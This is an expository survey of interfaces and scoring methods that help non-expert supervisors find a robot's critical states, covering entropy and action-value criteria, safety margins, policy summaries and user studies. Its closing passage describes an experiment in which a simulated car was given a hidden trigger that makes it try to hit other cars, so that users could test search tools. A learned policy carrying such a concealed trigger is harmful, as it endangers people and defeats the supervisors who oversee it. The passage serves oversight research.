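# Interfaces that let non-experts supervise robots through critical states

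## What it means to supervise a robot through critical states

A person who supervises a robot lets it act by itself, watches it and steps in when it runs into trouble. Nobody can follow every movement of a robot that works all day, so some interfaces direct the person's attention to critical states, in which the outcome depends strongly on which action the robot takes. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of an autonomous car on a highway. When no other vehicle is near, the state is not critical, because it hardly matters whether the car keeps its speed, speeds up or slows down slightly, or turns a little to either side. The state becomes critical when the vehicle directly in front slams on its brakes, because the car then has to slow down immediately.

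Checking what a robot would do in every possible situation is impossible. Huang and colleagues argue that it is also unnecessary for many tasks, because in most situations the robot's next action has little effect on how the task ends. They propose showing users how the robot acts in the few situations where its choice matters, called critical states, before anyone relies on it. Other interfaces apply the same idea while the robot is working, and alert a person when it reaches a critical state.

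### States, actions and values

The terms "state", "action" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. A state is a description of the robot's situation at one moment. In the highway simulator that Huang and colleagues used, the state was the car's lane, position and heading, plus the relative positions, headings and speeds of nearby cars. An action is something the robot can do next, which in that simulator meant changing the steering angle. The policy is the learned rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

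Training shapes the policy through reward, a score the designers set. The highway simulator added reward for forward progress and subtracted it for getting close to other cars, drifting from the lane's centre or steering sharply. The action value (or Q-value) is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state. Because it includes later rewards, it can be low for an action that does no immediate harm, such as holding speed towards a stopped car a hundred metres ahead.

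In a critical state, a few actions have high values, meaning they are expected to bring a lot of future reward, and most of the others have low values. The designer chooses how large this gap must be for a state to count as critical.

A state is critical when the choice of action matters to the outcome, whether or not the state is dangerous. If a car is about to crash and every available action leads to the same crash, the state is dangerous but not critical. An interface that flags only critical states would skip that moment and flag an earlier one, when the car could still steer away.

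The action values are also estimates, and training can leave them wrong. Huang and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose policy treats stopping as critical at a red light, when a pedestrian is on a crosswalk, and at an empty crosswalk. The empty crosswalk is a spurious critical state (a false positive), because little depends on what the car does there. The policy does not treat stopping as critical when a pedestrian crosses the road with no crosswalk in sight. This missed critical state (a false negative) is the more worrying mistake, because the car may not stop.

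### Two kinds of expertise

A person has to know something about crossing roads to spot either mistake. This is domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the task itself, such as how to drive or pack a box. Robotics expertise is knowledge of how robots sense, plan and move. The word "non-expert" tends to blur the two. A non-expert user is a supervisor who lacks one or both.

In *Robotic capabilities framework*, Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2025) worked on a project with an aviation organisation whose aircraft maintenance workers are experts in heavy jobs, from metalworking to taking assemblies apart, but know little about robots. Much of their expertise is tacit, learned by doing. In *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming*, Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang (2021) reviewed 45 papers on systems that let ordinary users program robots. They found that the specialists some of these systems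 serve, such as industrial and healthcare workers, also tend to have little or no background in robotics.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the reverse case. In the experiment, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored unknown tunnels. The eleven participants in the middle group had moderate knowledge of AI and robotics but were new to the simulator and the mission.

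*LEADOR* (2021), which presents a method for designing social robots together with their future users, describes the usual division of labor in robot design, in which domain experts know how the robot should behave and engineers turn that knowledge into code. When a robot halts in the middle of a task, the supervisor has no such partner at hand and has to rely on their own knowledge.

### The supervisor's three jobs

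The standard account of this work is the engineer Thomas Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control, devised for systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. As *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) restates it, the supervisor plans what the system should do, teaches it by turning the plan into instructions, monitors its progress, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the outcome. When a robot uses a learned policy, most of the teaching has happened before the supervisor arrives. The supervisor still has to decide whether to use the robot, notice when it needs help, and respond well.

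People usually decide whether to use a robot with little information. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a prospective passenger hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. She can't tell from that figure which situations the car still cannot handle. If she instead saw the car's critical states, including that empty crosswalk, she might refuse to ride. Another passenger who saw them might accept, already knowing to stay alert for pedestrians away from crosswalks.

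The tunnel experiment suggests why it is hard to notice when a robot is in trouble. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues showed every participant the same four recorded runs, each with a planned failure, and let them intervene once per run by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. Novices, who had little or no experience of AI, robotics or such simulations, intervened significantly earlier than the others. They reacted to visible signs, such as a robot standing still or close to a wall. More experienced participants tended to wait, because a stuck robot sometimes frees itself.

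To assess participants' responses, the researchers ran each simulation forward from the participant's waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel the robot then explored. The robot covered significantly more ground with help from the intermediate or experienced group than it did alone. With help from novices it did not, and some of their waypoints made it do worse. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, the novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged only 4.2. These results call for caution because the experienced group had five members, and the analysis of timing and ground covered appears to have counted each person's four runs as coming from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than data from 27 participants can support.

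In one of the four runs, the robot did better on average alone than with human help. It did not get stuck until late. Near the end of the mission, it turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a shorter, unexplored one. Few participants caught the mistake. This is an example of a critical state that didn't look like an emergency, because the robot was moving normally and simply chose the wrong way at a junction.

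A robot can take over some of the work of noticing critical states by asking for help, and most participants said they would prefer that. But a request does not improve the person's answer, and someone who would have placed a bad waypoint unprompted may well do the same when asked.

### Trust, awareness and workload

Three concepts from the psychology of automation describe how these jobs go wrong. The first is appropriate trust, which means relying on the robot where it performs well and intervening where it does not. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and describes cases of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some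 paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

Lee and See also point out that a person may trust a machine as a whole, or trust some of its functions and doubt others. Critical states are meant to inform this more specific kind of trust. A passenger who has seen them can rely on the car at red lights and stay ready to brake near jaywalkers, whereas the million-mile figure can only raise or lower her trust in the car as a whole.

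Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. This definition follows the engineer Mica Endsley's model, which *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies to people who assist automated vehicles from a distance. For example, a driver who sees brake lights must also understand that the gap is closing and anticipate that it will be gone in two seconds.

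Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. *Dual Frequency Head Maps* notes that psychologists have not agreed on a definition, but most definitions compare the task's demands with the person's available capacity.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that an automated system leaves its operator with two general kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes her and lists the side effects of this change in role, including a loss of situation awareness and over-reliance on systems that rarely fail. Supervising through critical states is meant to reduce the monitoring, but the person must still be fit to take over.

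### What the method asks of the user

Huang and colleagues write that the main drawback of their approach is that it places "significant responsibility and mental burden" on the user. The user has to judge whether each state the robot identifies as critical really is critical, whether the robot's action there is right, and what the whole set of states implies about situations it does not include.

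The hardest judgement is whether the robot has missed a critical state. The user can see a spurious critical state on the screen and reject it, but a missed one isn't shown, so she has to infer from a handful of examples which other states the robot would treat as critical, and then notice what is missing. The paper suggests studying how people make this inference and showing them further states, critical or not, to correct their mistakes. This might well help, although it also gives the user more to look at.

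The method also assumes that the user has domain knowledge. The authors think this is likely true of people who supervise a self-driving car or robots in a factory, but might not hold for more complex tasks. Even for cars and factories, the assumption seems optimistic given their own examples of supervisors. One is a passenger in a self-driving car, who may never have learned to drive. The other is an engineer supervising robot arms in a factory, who is the person most likely to know the robot better than the work. Yves Gaudet, who owns a plastics factory and has built robots for almost 40 years, complains in *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (2025) that engineers do not fit in well with the operators "who know the machines". This is one man's experience, and it concerns collaboration more than supervision, but it is a reason to ask who the supervisors are before assuming they know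 the task.

### Six questions for comparing settings

Huang and colleagues mention cars and factories in the same breath. How far the two really resemble each other, from the supervisor's side, depends on six questions:

1. How much time is there to respond?
2. Is stopping safe?
3. How varied are the critical states?
4. What knowledge does a response need?
5. How many robots does one person watch?
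6. Whom does an error harm?

A robot that can stop safely can wait for its supervisor. The robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) starts each step only after the operator validates the last one, so the operator sets the pace. It can also go back to the last known safe state if a step needs repeating. A car on a highway cannot safely stop in its lane to wait for someone to decide. In *ROSA*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) describe software that runs AI models for fleets of factory robots and lets the factory choose whether a robot stops, returns to a safe state, tries again or calls a person after a warning or failure. They add that factory robots differ in how much delay they can tolerate, since some stationary robots can work with slow computation while robots in changing surroundings need faster answers. Human delays are much longer than the computing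 delays they discuss.

How much a user can learn in advance depends on how varied the critical states are. In the factories that Jiang, Clemons and colleagues consider, robots carry out known production tasks, so a short set of examples might cover most of what goes wrong. Critical states on public roads are far more varied. Variety also affects what a user must know to respond. A user who repeats a bolting step has to judge only one bolt, while one who places a waypoint has to judge the terrain. In one of the tunnel runs, both novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

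Unlike a driver, who watches one car, a person in a warehouse or factory may be responsible for several machines and cannot follow them all, so detecting problems is left largely to the robots or to monitoring software. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues describe Amazon's warehouse operators as available to intervene when a robot fails to complete an action, encounters uncertainty or reaches a safety-critical state. Two robots can also need help at the same time.

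A robot's error in a factory may ruin a part, hold up the line, or injure a worker nearby. On the road, an error can injure passengers and strangers who never agreed to take part. The worse the possible harm, the more needless alerts a designer will accept to avoid missing a critical state, though each one takes some of the supervisor's attention.

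## How a critical state is computed

Before an interface can show a critical state or alert someone to one, a program must pick it out from the thousands of states a robot passes through. The program scores each state and compares the score with a threshold that the designer sets. Researchers have proposed several scores, which can give very different results for the same state.

### Two definitions from 2018

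Huang and colleagues offer one definition based on the policy and another based on action values. The policy-based one relies on the fact that many learned policies do not name a single action. They give every available action a probability, and the robot draws its next action accordingly. A state is critical if nearly all the probability falls on a few actions:

$$C_\pi = \{\, s \mid \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) < \tau \,\}$$

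Here $s$ is a state, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(\cdot|s)$ is the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in that state. $C_\pi$ is the set of states that are critical for this policy, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For a finite set of actions, it equals $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s)$. With four actions, entropy is highest, at about 1.39, when each has a probability of one quarter. It falls to about 0.17 if one action has 97% and the others 1% each, and to zero if the policy always picks the same action.

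Ordinary reinforcement learning can spoil this definition. It trains the policy only to collect reward, so if keeping speed on an empty road is worth slightly more than slowing a little, the policy may end up keeping speed every time. Its entropy is then close to zero on the empty road as well as behind a braking car, and every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the policy a bonus for randomness. Training maximises the expected value of

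$$\sum_k \gamma^k \left[ R(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_k)) \right]$$

where $k$ counts time steps, $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_k$ in state $s_k$ and arriving in $s_{k+1}$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. A policy trained this way varies its actions wherever variety costs little, and stops varying them where a wrong choice is expensive.

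The value-based definition compares the best action with the average one:

$$C_\pi = \{\, s \mid \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - m(s) > \tau \,\}$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, $\max_a$ selects the highest value, and $m(s)$ is the average over all available actions. The difference between the highest value and the average is the reward the robot can expect to lose by choosing an action at random instead of the best one. Steering is continuous, so the designer first has to divide its range into steps.

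Huang and colleagues found the value-based definition more reliable in practice because a policy can receive the entropy bonus without actually behaving randomly. Their example is action clipping, where the simulator reduces any command beyond a physical limit to that limit. Suppose a car must turn hard left and its wheels can turn no further than 30 degrees. A policy that issues commands anywhere between 30 and 90 degrees receives a large bonus, although the wheels turn exactly 30 degrees each time. Because the policy's entropy is high, the program overlooks a critical state. Clipping affects action values less because they depend on each command's outcome.

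### Four states and four scores

Another common measure subtracts the worst action value from the best. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a method for summarising a program's behaviour in short clips, and this measure decides which moments go in. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

where $I(s)$ is the importance of the state. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a variant that subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst.

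An invented example shows how these measures differ. A car has four possible actions, and the table lists their values in four situations. The entropy column assumes an ideal maximum-entropy policy with $\alpha = 1$, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$.

| Situation | Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
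| Open road | 10, 9.8, 9.7, 9.9 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.38 |
| One way to avoid a crash | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |
| Two ways to avoid a crash | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Unavoidable crash | −10, −10, −10, −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

None of the measures flags the unavoidable crash, which is dangerous but not critical. A designer who wants an alarm for it needs a different quantity, such as the value of the best action, which has dropped from 10 to −10.

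Best-minus-worst gives the same score whether one action avoids a crash or two do. It also gives a high score when only one action is terrible, and a car on a highway nearly always has such an action, since it could swerve into the barrier. A state with values of (10, 9.9, 9.9, 0) is fairly relaxed because three of the four actions are fine, yet best-minus-worst scores it 10, the same as an emergency. Best-minus-average scores it 2.55. The second-best variant errs in the other direction, scoring the state with two safe actions 0, lower than even the open road, although half of the available actions end in a crash.

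Best-minus-average looks the most sensible of the three here, but its score depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the designer divides the steering range more finely, so that the one good action becomes three nearly identical ones, the values might change from (10, 0, 0, 0) to (10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0). The score then drops from 7.5 to 5, even though the road is the same.

Entropy depends on the bonus weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 instead of 1, the policy picks the best action on the open road about 86% of the time, and entropy there falls to 0.46. The state with two ways out has an entropy of 0.69, so any threshold high enough to flag it also flags the open road.

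### Safety margins

A score of 7.5 means little to a supervisor who doesn't know how the designer set the rewards. It is also only an estimate, and may be wrong. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems by measuring what random actions really cost. They define the true criticality of a moment as

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

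$R_\gamma$ is the total discounted reward from time $t$ onwards, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes expected value. The first term is the expected reward when the program follows its policy $\pi$. The second is the expected reward under $\pi'(t,n)$, which is the same policy except that it takes $n$ random actions in a row, starting at time $t$. If $n$ is 1 and the policy always takes the best action, the formula gives Huang and colleagues' best-minus-average score, computed from actual outcomes instead of estimates.

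To measure true criticality, the researchers run a simulator up to the chosen moment and record how much reward the program goes on to collect. They then rewind, substitute random actions, and repeat until they know the average loss of reward precisely enough. This is far too slow to do while a robot is working, so during operation they use a proxy criticality, a quick score that tends to rise with true criticality. Their proxy is the gap between the best and worst actions, computed from action values for one program and from the logarithms of the action probabilities for another.

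They linked the proxy score to true criticality by playing 1,000 games and computing both at one moment in each. For each proxy score, they estimated a ceiling that true criticality exceeds only 5% of the time. The safety margin is the largest number of consecutive random actions for which this ceiling stays within the loss the user will tolerate. For example, if the user tolerates a loss of one point and the margin is four, then in about 95% of moments with that proxy score, four random actions in a row would lose one point or less on average, although a single unlucky run may lose more. A person can understand this without knowing what an action value is.

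In games that the researchers had kept aside, true criticality stayed below the ceilings in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the program and the number of random actions. But the calibration left out the 5% of sampled moments with the highest proxy scores, where data were thin, so a very high score may fall outside the table.

The best-known result comes from Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player's ship shoots at approaching enemies. For a program trained with the A3C method, 47% of losses fell in the lowest 5% of safety margins. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. Margins also shrank as a loss approached. With a tolerance of one point, this program could take about nine random actions at an average moment but only two or three just before its ship was destroyed.

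More than half of the losses came at moments outside the flagged 5%, so a supervisor should not expect the flags to catch half of all accidents. For a second program, trained with a method called APE-X, the flagged moments covered only 22% of losses. The figures also describe the last step before the ship was destroyed, which in a video game lasts a fraction of a second, so a person could hardly read an alert in that time.

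Most alerts would also be false alarms. If a game took 2,000 decisions and ended in one loss, the lowest 5% of margins would cover 100 decisions, at most one of which immediately preceded the loss. Preventing the loss also requires someone who knows a better move. Grushin and colleagues did not test their margins with human supervisors. They list such a study as future work, along with checking whether margins computed in a simulator hold in the real world.

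Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality also comes out low when the robot's own choice is bad, because it compares that choice with random actions. Suppose one of four actions would earn 10, the other three would earn nothing, and the robot is about to take one of those three. A random action would earn 2.5 on average, so true criticality is 0 minus 2.5, or −2.5, even though a competent supervisor could gain 10. Grushin and colleagues argue that the proxy score usually stays high in such cases, because the program has encountered similar scenes in which its choice did matter. The shrinking margins before a loss support this argument, but the 22% suggests that the score does not stay high reliably.

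### Small errors at the wrong moment

Random actions are an odd model of how a trained robot fails. An arm that has learned to pick up a hammer will not suddenly fling its gripper at the ceiling, but it may close the gripper a centimetre to the left of the handle. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define criticality as the worst damage that such a small error can do. Their robots learn by imitation, copying recorded human demonstrations without any reward, so there are no action values to begin with. The researchers train an estimate, $F$, of how likely the task is to fail, and score each state in a demonstration by

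$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} \big[\, F(s, a^*+\delta) - F(s, a^*) \,\big]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the human demonstrator took in that state, $\delta$ is a small change to that action, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Higher values of $F$ mean a worse outcome. To find the most harmful change, the researchers train a second network, an adversary, to nudge the robot's movements so that the task fails.

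In a simulated hammering task, the score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before touching it. Huang and colleagues' best-minus-average score did not flag this phase and peaked during contact instead. The earlier peak is more useful to a supervisor, who can correct a misaligned gripper more easily before it closes.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the older score. Ciftci and colleagues computed that score's action values from runs of a fixed imitation policy, which rarely tries the arbitrary actions included in the score's average, whereas Huang and colleagues' training explored such actions. But many robot arms now learn by imitation, so this disadvantage is realistic.

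A more direct test supports the new measure. In the hammering task, the researchers let the adversary interfere only in the 10% of steps with the highest scores, and the success rate fell by 20 percentage points. The same interference in a random 10% of steps lowered it by 1 point. In a cube-stacking task, interfering in 5% of steps lowered the success rate by 13 points when the steps were the highest-scoring ones and by 6 points when they were random. Random nudges of the same maximum size, applied at the high-scoring steps, reduced success by only 3 points in hammering and 1 in stacking. The danger comes from errors in particular directions, which averaging over random errors largely hides.

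This method requires someone to deliberately let the robot fail. On a real arm, the adversary needed 50 practice runs to learn to disrupt cube stacking and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The adversary also needs enough training. When the researchers used the adversary and failure estimate from halfway through training, the scores identified vulnerable moments no better than chance on three of four simulated tasks.

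So far, the measure has been used to improve training by giving critical moments more weight. The paper mentions that it could also trigger intervention during operation, but reports no tests of this with supervisors.

### When disagreement marks a critical state

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, measure criticality without a reward or an adversary. They work with vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model can propose a different movement each time it runs, even from the same image. The researchers draw 32 candidate movements in each state and measure how far apart they are:

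$$u_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}_k\big[z_{t,j}^{(k)}\big]$$

The network represents candidate $k$ at time $t$ internally as a list of $d$ numbers, and $z_{t,j}^{(k)}$ is the $j$-th of them. $\mathrm{Var}_k$ is the variance of that number across the candidates, so $u_t$ is the average variance. $u_t$ tends to be low while the arm moves through free space and high just before it grasps or places something. Park and colleagues treat high values as critical and use them to train a second network that chooses among the candidates.

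This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who call a state critical when the policy's actions hardly vary. There is also an older disagreement over the same quantity. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) compute the entropy of a program's actions, rescaled from 0 to 1, and treat high values as a sign that the program is uncertain and could ask a person for help.

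The two measures do not contradict each other, because actions vary for different reasons in the two kinds of policy. Maximum-entropy training gives a policy a bonus for varying its actions, so the policy varies them where it has learned that they are about equally good and repeats one action where it has learned that the alternatives would earn much less reward. An imitation policy gets no such bonus. Its candidate actions may differ because the human demonstrators did different things or because the training data left the right movement unclear. Low entropy in a maximum-entropy policy therefore marks states where it has learned that only a few actions will do, while wide disagreement among an imitation policy's candidates marks states where training has not settled on one.

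A supervisor could use both entropy and disagreement among the candidates. If a car brakes every time a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk, entropy is low and the candidates agree, so this is a good state to show a passenger who wants to know what the car has learned. At a junction with an unfamiliar layout, the candidates might produce three different actions. A person should probably look at that state, even though the variety would count as harmless under a maximum-entropy reading.

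Disagreement is still a rough guide to what matters, because two movements can differ widely and both succeed, as when an arm can pass an obstacle on either side. Park and colleagues checked this in 500 simulated states. They ran every candidate from each state and measured how often the task succeeded. They then subtracted the average success rate of all the candidates from that of the best one, which is Huang and colleagues' formula restricted to actions the robot might really take. The rank correlation between this difference and disagreement was 0.49, where 1 would mean that both measures put the states in the same order. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal, but an alert based on it alone would misjudge many states.

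The benefit on a real arm was also modest. When the second network's training favoured states with high disagreement, success rose from 65.6% to 71.9%, which is six more successes in 96 attempts (24 at each of four tasks).

### What the robot's own estimates miss

Most of these scores come from the robot's own networks, so they inherit those networks' errors. The car mentioned earlier, which has not learned to stop for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, might estimate values of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.9 for braking, holding speed, steering left and steering right. Its best-minus-average score would then be 0.1. If the true values are 10 for braking and −100 for everything else, the score should be 82.5. No threshold can fix this, because the estimates look the same as those for an open road. Disagreement fails in the same way if all 32 candidates make the same mistake.

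A program can perform well and still make such errors. One program that Grushin and colleagues trained to play Pong won by nearly the maximum score, yet its network appeared to underestimate how much was at stake in some positions. True criticality can expose these errors because it measures outcomes, but only for events that the simulator includes. If the simulator has no pedestrians who cross in the middle of the road, the results will not show that they are missing.

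A badly chosen reward can create spurious critical states as well. Sequeira and Gervasio trained several programs on a version of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. They penalised one program 10,000 points for drowning and 200 for being hit by a car. It never drowned in 2,000 test games, but it also never got past the first level. The gap between its best and worst action values would probably be very large at the riverbank, even though the frog risks one life there, as it does on the road.

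One partial remedy that needs no value estimates is to count how often a program has visited each state and flag the rare ones, where it has had little chance to learn. Sequeira and Gervasio, who use this method, point out that rare states need not be critical. For example, a corner of a maze may be hard to reach but irrelevant to getting out. Counting also works best when there are few states. Their Frogger programs registered only which of six things lay in each of four directions, which allows at most 1,296 states. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so a simple count would flag nearly everything it sees.

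## Showing users a robot's critical states before they rely on it

A score can flag hundreds of states in one recording, far more than a user will look at. Designers therefore reduce them to a policy summary, a small set of states or clips that shows how the robot behaves.

The usual alternative is to let people learn by using the robot. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, writes that a passenger might need hours or even days in an autonomous car to get a feel for how it drives and which situations it can handle. Until then, she may fail to take over in a situation it can't handle, or grab the wheel when it does something odd but safe. In a highly structured place such as a factory, someone could instead list how the robot acts in every possible situation, but Huang points out that this is impossible for traffic or a crowded hotel lobby.

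### Choosing ten states

In their highway simulator, Huang and colleagues let the policy drive for 10,000 timesteps and recorded every state. They scored the states by action value and kept the highest-scoring 10%, or 1,000 states. Many of these were likely to be near-duplicates, since a car closing in on another passes through a run of similar states. They therefore used k-means++, a clustering algorithm, to sort the 1,000 states into ten groups, and picked the most critical state from each. The user saw what the car did in those ten states.

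The algorithm uses the policy's own neural network to measure how similar two states are. Before the network produces an action, its last internal layer reduces the state to a list of numbers. The algorithm groups states with similar lists, so nobody has to define by hand what makes two traffic scenes alike. The drawback is that the groups depend on what the network has learned. If a network driving on a real road had never learned to distinguish cyclists from motorcyclists, scenes with either might land in the same group, and the user would see only one of those scenes.

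The 10% cut-off is also relative, so every policy yields ten states, even one that rates its actions about equally in every state. The summary cannot include a situation that never came up during the recording.

Huang and colleagues explain how seeing the ten states should help the user later, when she supervises the robot and can take control. If she does not think a situation is critical, she has no reason to step in. If she and the policy both treat it as critical, she has already seen and approved what the robot does in such situations, so she can leave it alone. If she thinks it is critical and the policy does not, she should take control immediately. Without having seen the ten states, she could not tell the second case from the third.

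### Testing each kind of error in Pong

The researchers ran two user studies to find out whether people reason this way. The first used Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The researchers created the sets of critical states by hand so that each contained at most one error. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and divided them among six conditions. One group saw a correct set. Another saw a set with a critical state missing, two saw sets with a spurious state (mildly spurious in one, clearly in the other), and a fifth saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state. The sixth group saw no states and learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

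Participants then rated the policy and said whether they would take control in each of six game positions. They had agreed beforehand that only two of the six were critical.

Seeing a wrong action sharply lowered people's trust in the policy, their willingness to use it and their belief that it could manage without help (p < 0.0001 for all three). Missed and spurious critical states had no significant effect on these ratings. People who saw them tended to take control more often in the two critical positions, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

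This is a concern for the method, because a missed critical state is the error that should prompt the user to take control. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. Someone who has watched it hit one ball may well assume that it can hit another coming from above. The study also had only about a dozen people per group, so it could detect only large effects and does not establish that users ignore missing critical states.

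Almost half of the people who saw a correct set still chose to take control in a critical position, even though they had watched the policy handle a similar one correctly. This group tended to take control less often than people who knew only the win rate. Perhaps they thought "critical" meant they should step in. Taking control also had no consequences, since they were only answering a question, whereas a driver who grabs the wheel needlessly can cause an accident.

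### Two cars that crash almost equally often

The second study used two policies that had actually learned to steer through slower highway traffic, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The better policy crashed once per 700 timesteps and the worse one once per 640, about 9% more often. The cars could steer but not brake, so they often faced situations where a crash was inevitable. These crashes helped hide the worse policy's failures in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle.

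Each of the 60 online participants judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, a second watched a one-minute recording of each, and a third saw how each acted in random states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic scenes, seven of them critical.

People who had seen the critical states took control significantly more from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. Trust ratings leaned towards the better policy, but not significantly. Participants did agree significantly more with the better policy about which states were critical (p = 0.01), which makes sense because at least two of the worse policy's ten states were visibly spurious.

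The same group was also less likely to take control of either policy in the critical scenes than people who had seen a recording or random states. Huang and colleagues present this as a gain in trust, which is probably right for the better policy. The result is mixed for the worse policy, because it fails in two of those seven scenes and leaving it alone there would be a mistake. Seeing critical states helped people compare the two cars, but it may also have made them too relaxed about the worse one.

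The study compared only one pair of policies, so the result may depend on how obvious the errors were in those twenty pictures. Huang and colleagues also leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but whose critical states look wrong. They suspect that users should not trust it, because it is likely to fail in situations it wasn't trained on.

### Video summaries

A still picture shows little of how the robot got into a situation. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in the same year, shows short videos instead. The program records many runs, finds the moments with the highest importance scores, and cuts a clip around each one to show what came before and after. In one later use, each clip included ten states on either side of the important one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, leaves out moments that closely resemble those already in the summary.

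The original user study used Pacman, in which the player collects pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, participants watched summaries of three programs with increasing amounts of training. Clips chosen by importance did more than clips chosen in other ways to help them judge which programs were better. In the highway study, critical states also helped people tell a well-trained policy from a less trained one.

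Later results are more mixed. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify a program's priorities, such as whether it puts speed above staying in the right-hand lane. They analysed answers from 127 people for a highway game and 159 for Pacman. In Pacman, people did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with clips of randomly sampled moments (p = 0.002), but the choice of clips made no significant difference in the highway game. The researchers suspect that the highway game allows too few distinct behaviours for the choice to matter.

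The importance score may also have contributed to the difference. For the highway, Septon and colleagues used the gap between the best and worst values, which can be large even in relaxed traffic, and for Pacman they used the gap between the best and second-best values. They did not test whether this explains the difference.

Reward decomposition also helped in both games. The program learns a separate action value for each kind of reward, and the user sees these values as bars. For a highway scene, the bars might show that most of the car's expected future reward comes from changing lanes. One program earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw only HIGHLIGHTS clips identified that preference 26% of the time. With bars, the figure was 44% for randomly sampled scenes and 55% for HIGHLIGHTS scenes, although the margins of error overlap. A clip shows what the robot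 did in an important moment but not why. The bars give part of the reason, but designers have to build the decomposition into the program's training. Participants in the highway study were no more confident with the bars than without them, so asking users how sure they felt would not have revealed the benefit.

Showing only one kind of moment can also mislead users. Sequeira and Gervasio made video summaries of programs with different strengths and weaknesses, choosing the clips in several ways. Viewers who saw only good or only bad moments expected the wrong level of performance. Viewers who saw both the states a program visited often and those it rarely visited got an accurate impression of its general ability. A designer could therefore add a few ordinary moments to a set of critical ones. These would be a supplement at best, because random moments alone did not help people tell the two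 highway policies apart.

### Letting the user ask

All these summaries use a formula to select what the user sees, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user choose. She fills in menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, she might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. The software translates her choices into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, and searches a library of recorded runs for matching clips. Someone who knows the task must first define the menu terms. The version for a highway simulator allowed 30,000 different queries.

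To compare ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS, the researchers hid a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car below it on the screen, and from then on it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students, who had all taken a course in AI or machine learning, tried to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five browsed up to forty HIGHLIGHTS clips. Everyone first watched two clips of the fault and suggested causes, then used their assigned system to check those causes.

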